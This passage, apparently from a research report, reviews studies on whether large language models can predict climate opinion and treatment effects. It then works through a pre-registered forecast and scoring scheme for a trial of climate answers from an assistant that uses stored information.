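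*Can large language models estimate public opinion about global warming?*, from the George Mason University Center for Climate Change Communication, reports that GPT-4 estimated opinion more accurately when given respondents' climate attitudes and behavior as well as their demographics. A forecaster could use a model this way to estimate answers to a question missing from a survey, but someone would still have to run the survey.

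*Large language models accurately predict public perceptions of support for climate action* (Powdthavee and Geiger, 2026) reports the most encouraging climate result. People in 125 countries estimated what share of their compatriots would give 1% of their income to fight climate change, and four models had to predict those estimates. Claude 3.5 Haiku, the most accurate, was off by about 5 percentage points on average, about the same as a standard regression. It did best when it was given the number of people in each country who were willing to pay, and its error rose to about 7.6 points when it was given only the country's name. This supports using a model for a rough estimate where no one has run a survey, preferably in a rich, well-connected country, because the models did worse elsewhere. It doesn't show that a model can predict how a personalized answer would change those perceptions.

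In *Can LLMs Emulate Human Belief Dynamics?*, Proma, Druckman and colleagues (2026) tested belief change directly. They gave 12 models the demographics and personality traits of 341 people. These people had rated statements about immigration or oil and fuel, seen other people's views, and then had a chance to revise their ratings. The models' changes corresponded only weakly to those of the people they imitated, and 11 of the 12 followed other people's views more closely than humans did. Using models like these to simulate how a chatbot's effect spreads between friends would probably exaggerate the spread. The profiles contained no political history, so richer ones might help.

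A model can also produce realistic answers and still get the effect of a message wrong. Li and Ji (2026), in *Statistical realism is not evidence that LLMs can estimate treatment effects*, simulated 59,508 participants from 62 countries in an experiment with 11 climate interventions. Three models predicted individual answers almost as well as simple regressions did, but their errors on the interventions' effects were about twice as large, at roughly 9 percentage points. Much of that error came from predicting what people would do rather than what they believed. Showing the models examples from similar people made their individual answers more accurate but usually made the estimated effects worse. A forecaster who checks simulations only against survey answers could therefore choose one that estimates effects less accurately.

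These three were small, older models. Newer ones do better when researchers ask them to forecast an effect directly instead of answering as each respondent. Vivalt (2026), in *Can Artificial Intelligence Forecast Treatment Effects in Economics?*, gave models the published plans of economics studies and compared their forecasts with results released later. GPT-6 Astra's median error was 0.053 SD, compared with 0.082 SD for predicting the average effect in other papers. On a scale with an SD of 30, 0.053 SD is 1.6 points. Forecasts this accurate could help a forecaster choose a plausible range for a trial among people who ask about climate, but the error is more than six times the high-case population forecast.

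Models can also assist an experiment without replacing its participants. *Using large language models as a source of human behavioral data* (Van Loon and Kanopka, 2026) describes when adding model predictions to human answers makes the results more precise. The gain depends on how well the predictions match the people's answers. The highest correlation that any of Proma's models achieved for people's initial ratings was 0.31. Predictions with that correlation would reduce the number of participants needed by about 10%. An earlier answer from the same person, correlated at 0.8, would reduce it by 64%.

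### What to publish beforehand

A forecaster should publish a dated forecast before anyone collects the data, because someone who has already seen the results can always find a reason why they fit the forecast. The forecast should address a question that a single number can answer. Such questions are hard to write in advance. Vivalt's models wrote 14,103 questions from the plans of 39 studies, but only 5,307 could be matched to a reported result.

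The example below is for a trial among people who doubt climate science. It uses the input ranges from the population forecast and assumes the trial's result has a standard error of 0.5 points. Achieving that standard error would take about 2,600 people per group with good baseline answers.

| Part of the record | Example |
|---|---|
| Comparison | Climate answers that use stored information, against climate answers that don't |
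| People | US adults classified as Doubtful or Dismissive in an earlier survey, assigned when they first ask about climate |
| Outcome question | "How much do you agree that human activities are the main cause of global warming?" (0 to 100) |
| Date | Survey 7 days after the first question, with results by December 31, 2027 |
| Difference in the answer | 1.1 stance points (0.3 to 4) |
| Conversations with stored information | 40% (20% to 80%) |
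| Opinion change per stance point | 0.84 points (0.42 to 1.68) |
| Half-life of the effect | 25 days (14 to 43) |
| Forecast of the measured difference | Mean −0.5 points, with an 80% range from −1.3 to +0.3 |
| Score | Squared error of the mean, compared with the score for predicting zero |

Multiplying the middle values of the inputs and allowing for a week of fading gives an effect of −0.3 points, but the mean forecast is −0.5 because a few combinations of high inputs produce very large effects. Expected squared error is lowest at the mean, so a forecaster who submitted −0.3 would expect a worse score. The 80% range includes positive values because the trial has sampling error, even though every input implies a negative effect.

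Vivalt also subtracts the squared standard error from the squared error of the forecast, so that forecasters aren't blamed for noise in the trial. If the trial found −1.2, the scores would be:

forecast of −0.5: 0.7² − 0.5² = 0.24

forecast of zero: 1.2² − 0.5² = 1.19

Lower scores are better, so the forecast would beat a forecast of no change. But a good score on one result could be luck, and a score can be negative when the forecast lands close to a noisy result. The forecaster should therefore publish separate forecasts for several segments, assistants and dates, and average the scores. The forecaster should also check that about 80% of results fall inside the forecast ranges.

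Forecasters should check each input against its own outcome, on its own date. Suppose an audit during the trial found that answers differed by 2.2 stance points instead of the forecast 1.1, and that each point changed opinion by 0.42 instead of 0.84. The two errors would cancel, and the trial could match the forecast exactly. A forecaster who had recorded only the final number would carry both errors into the next forecast.
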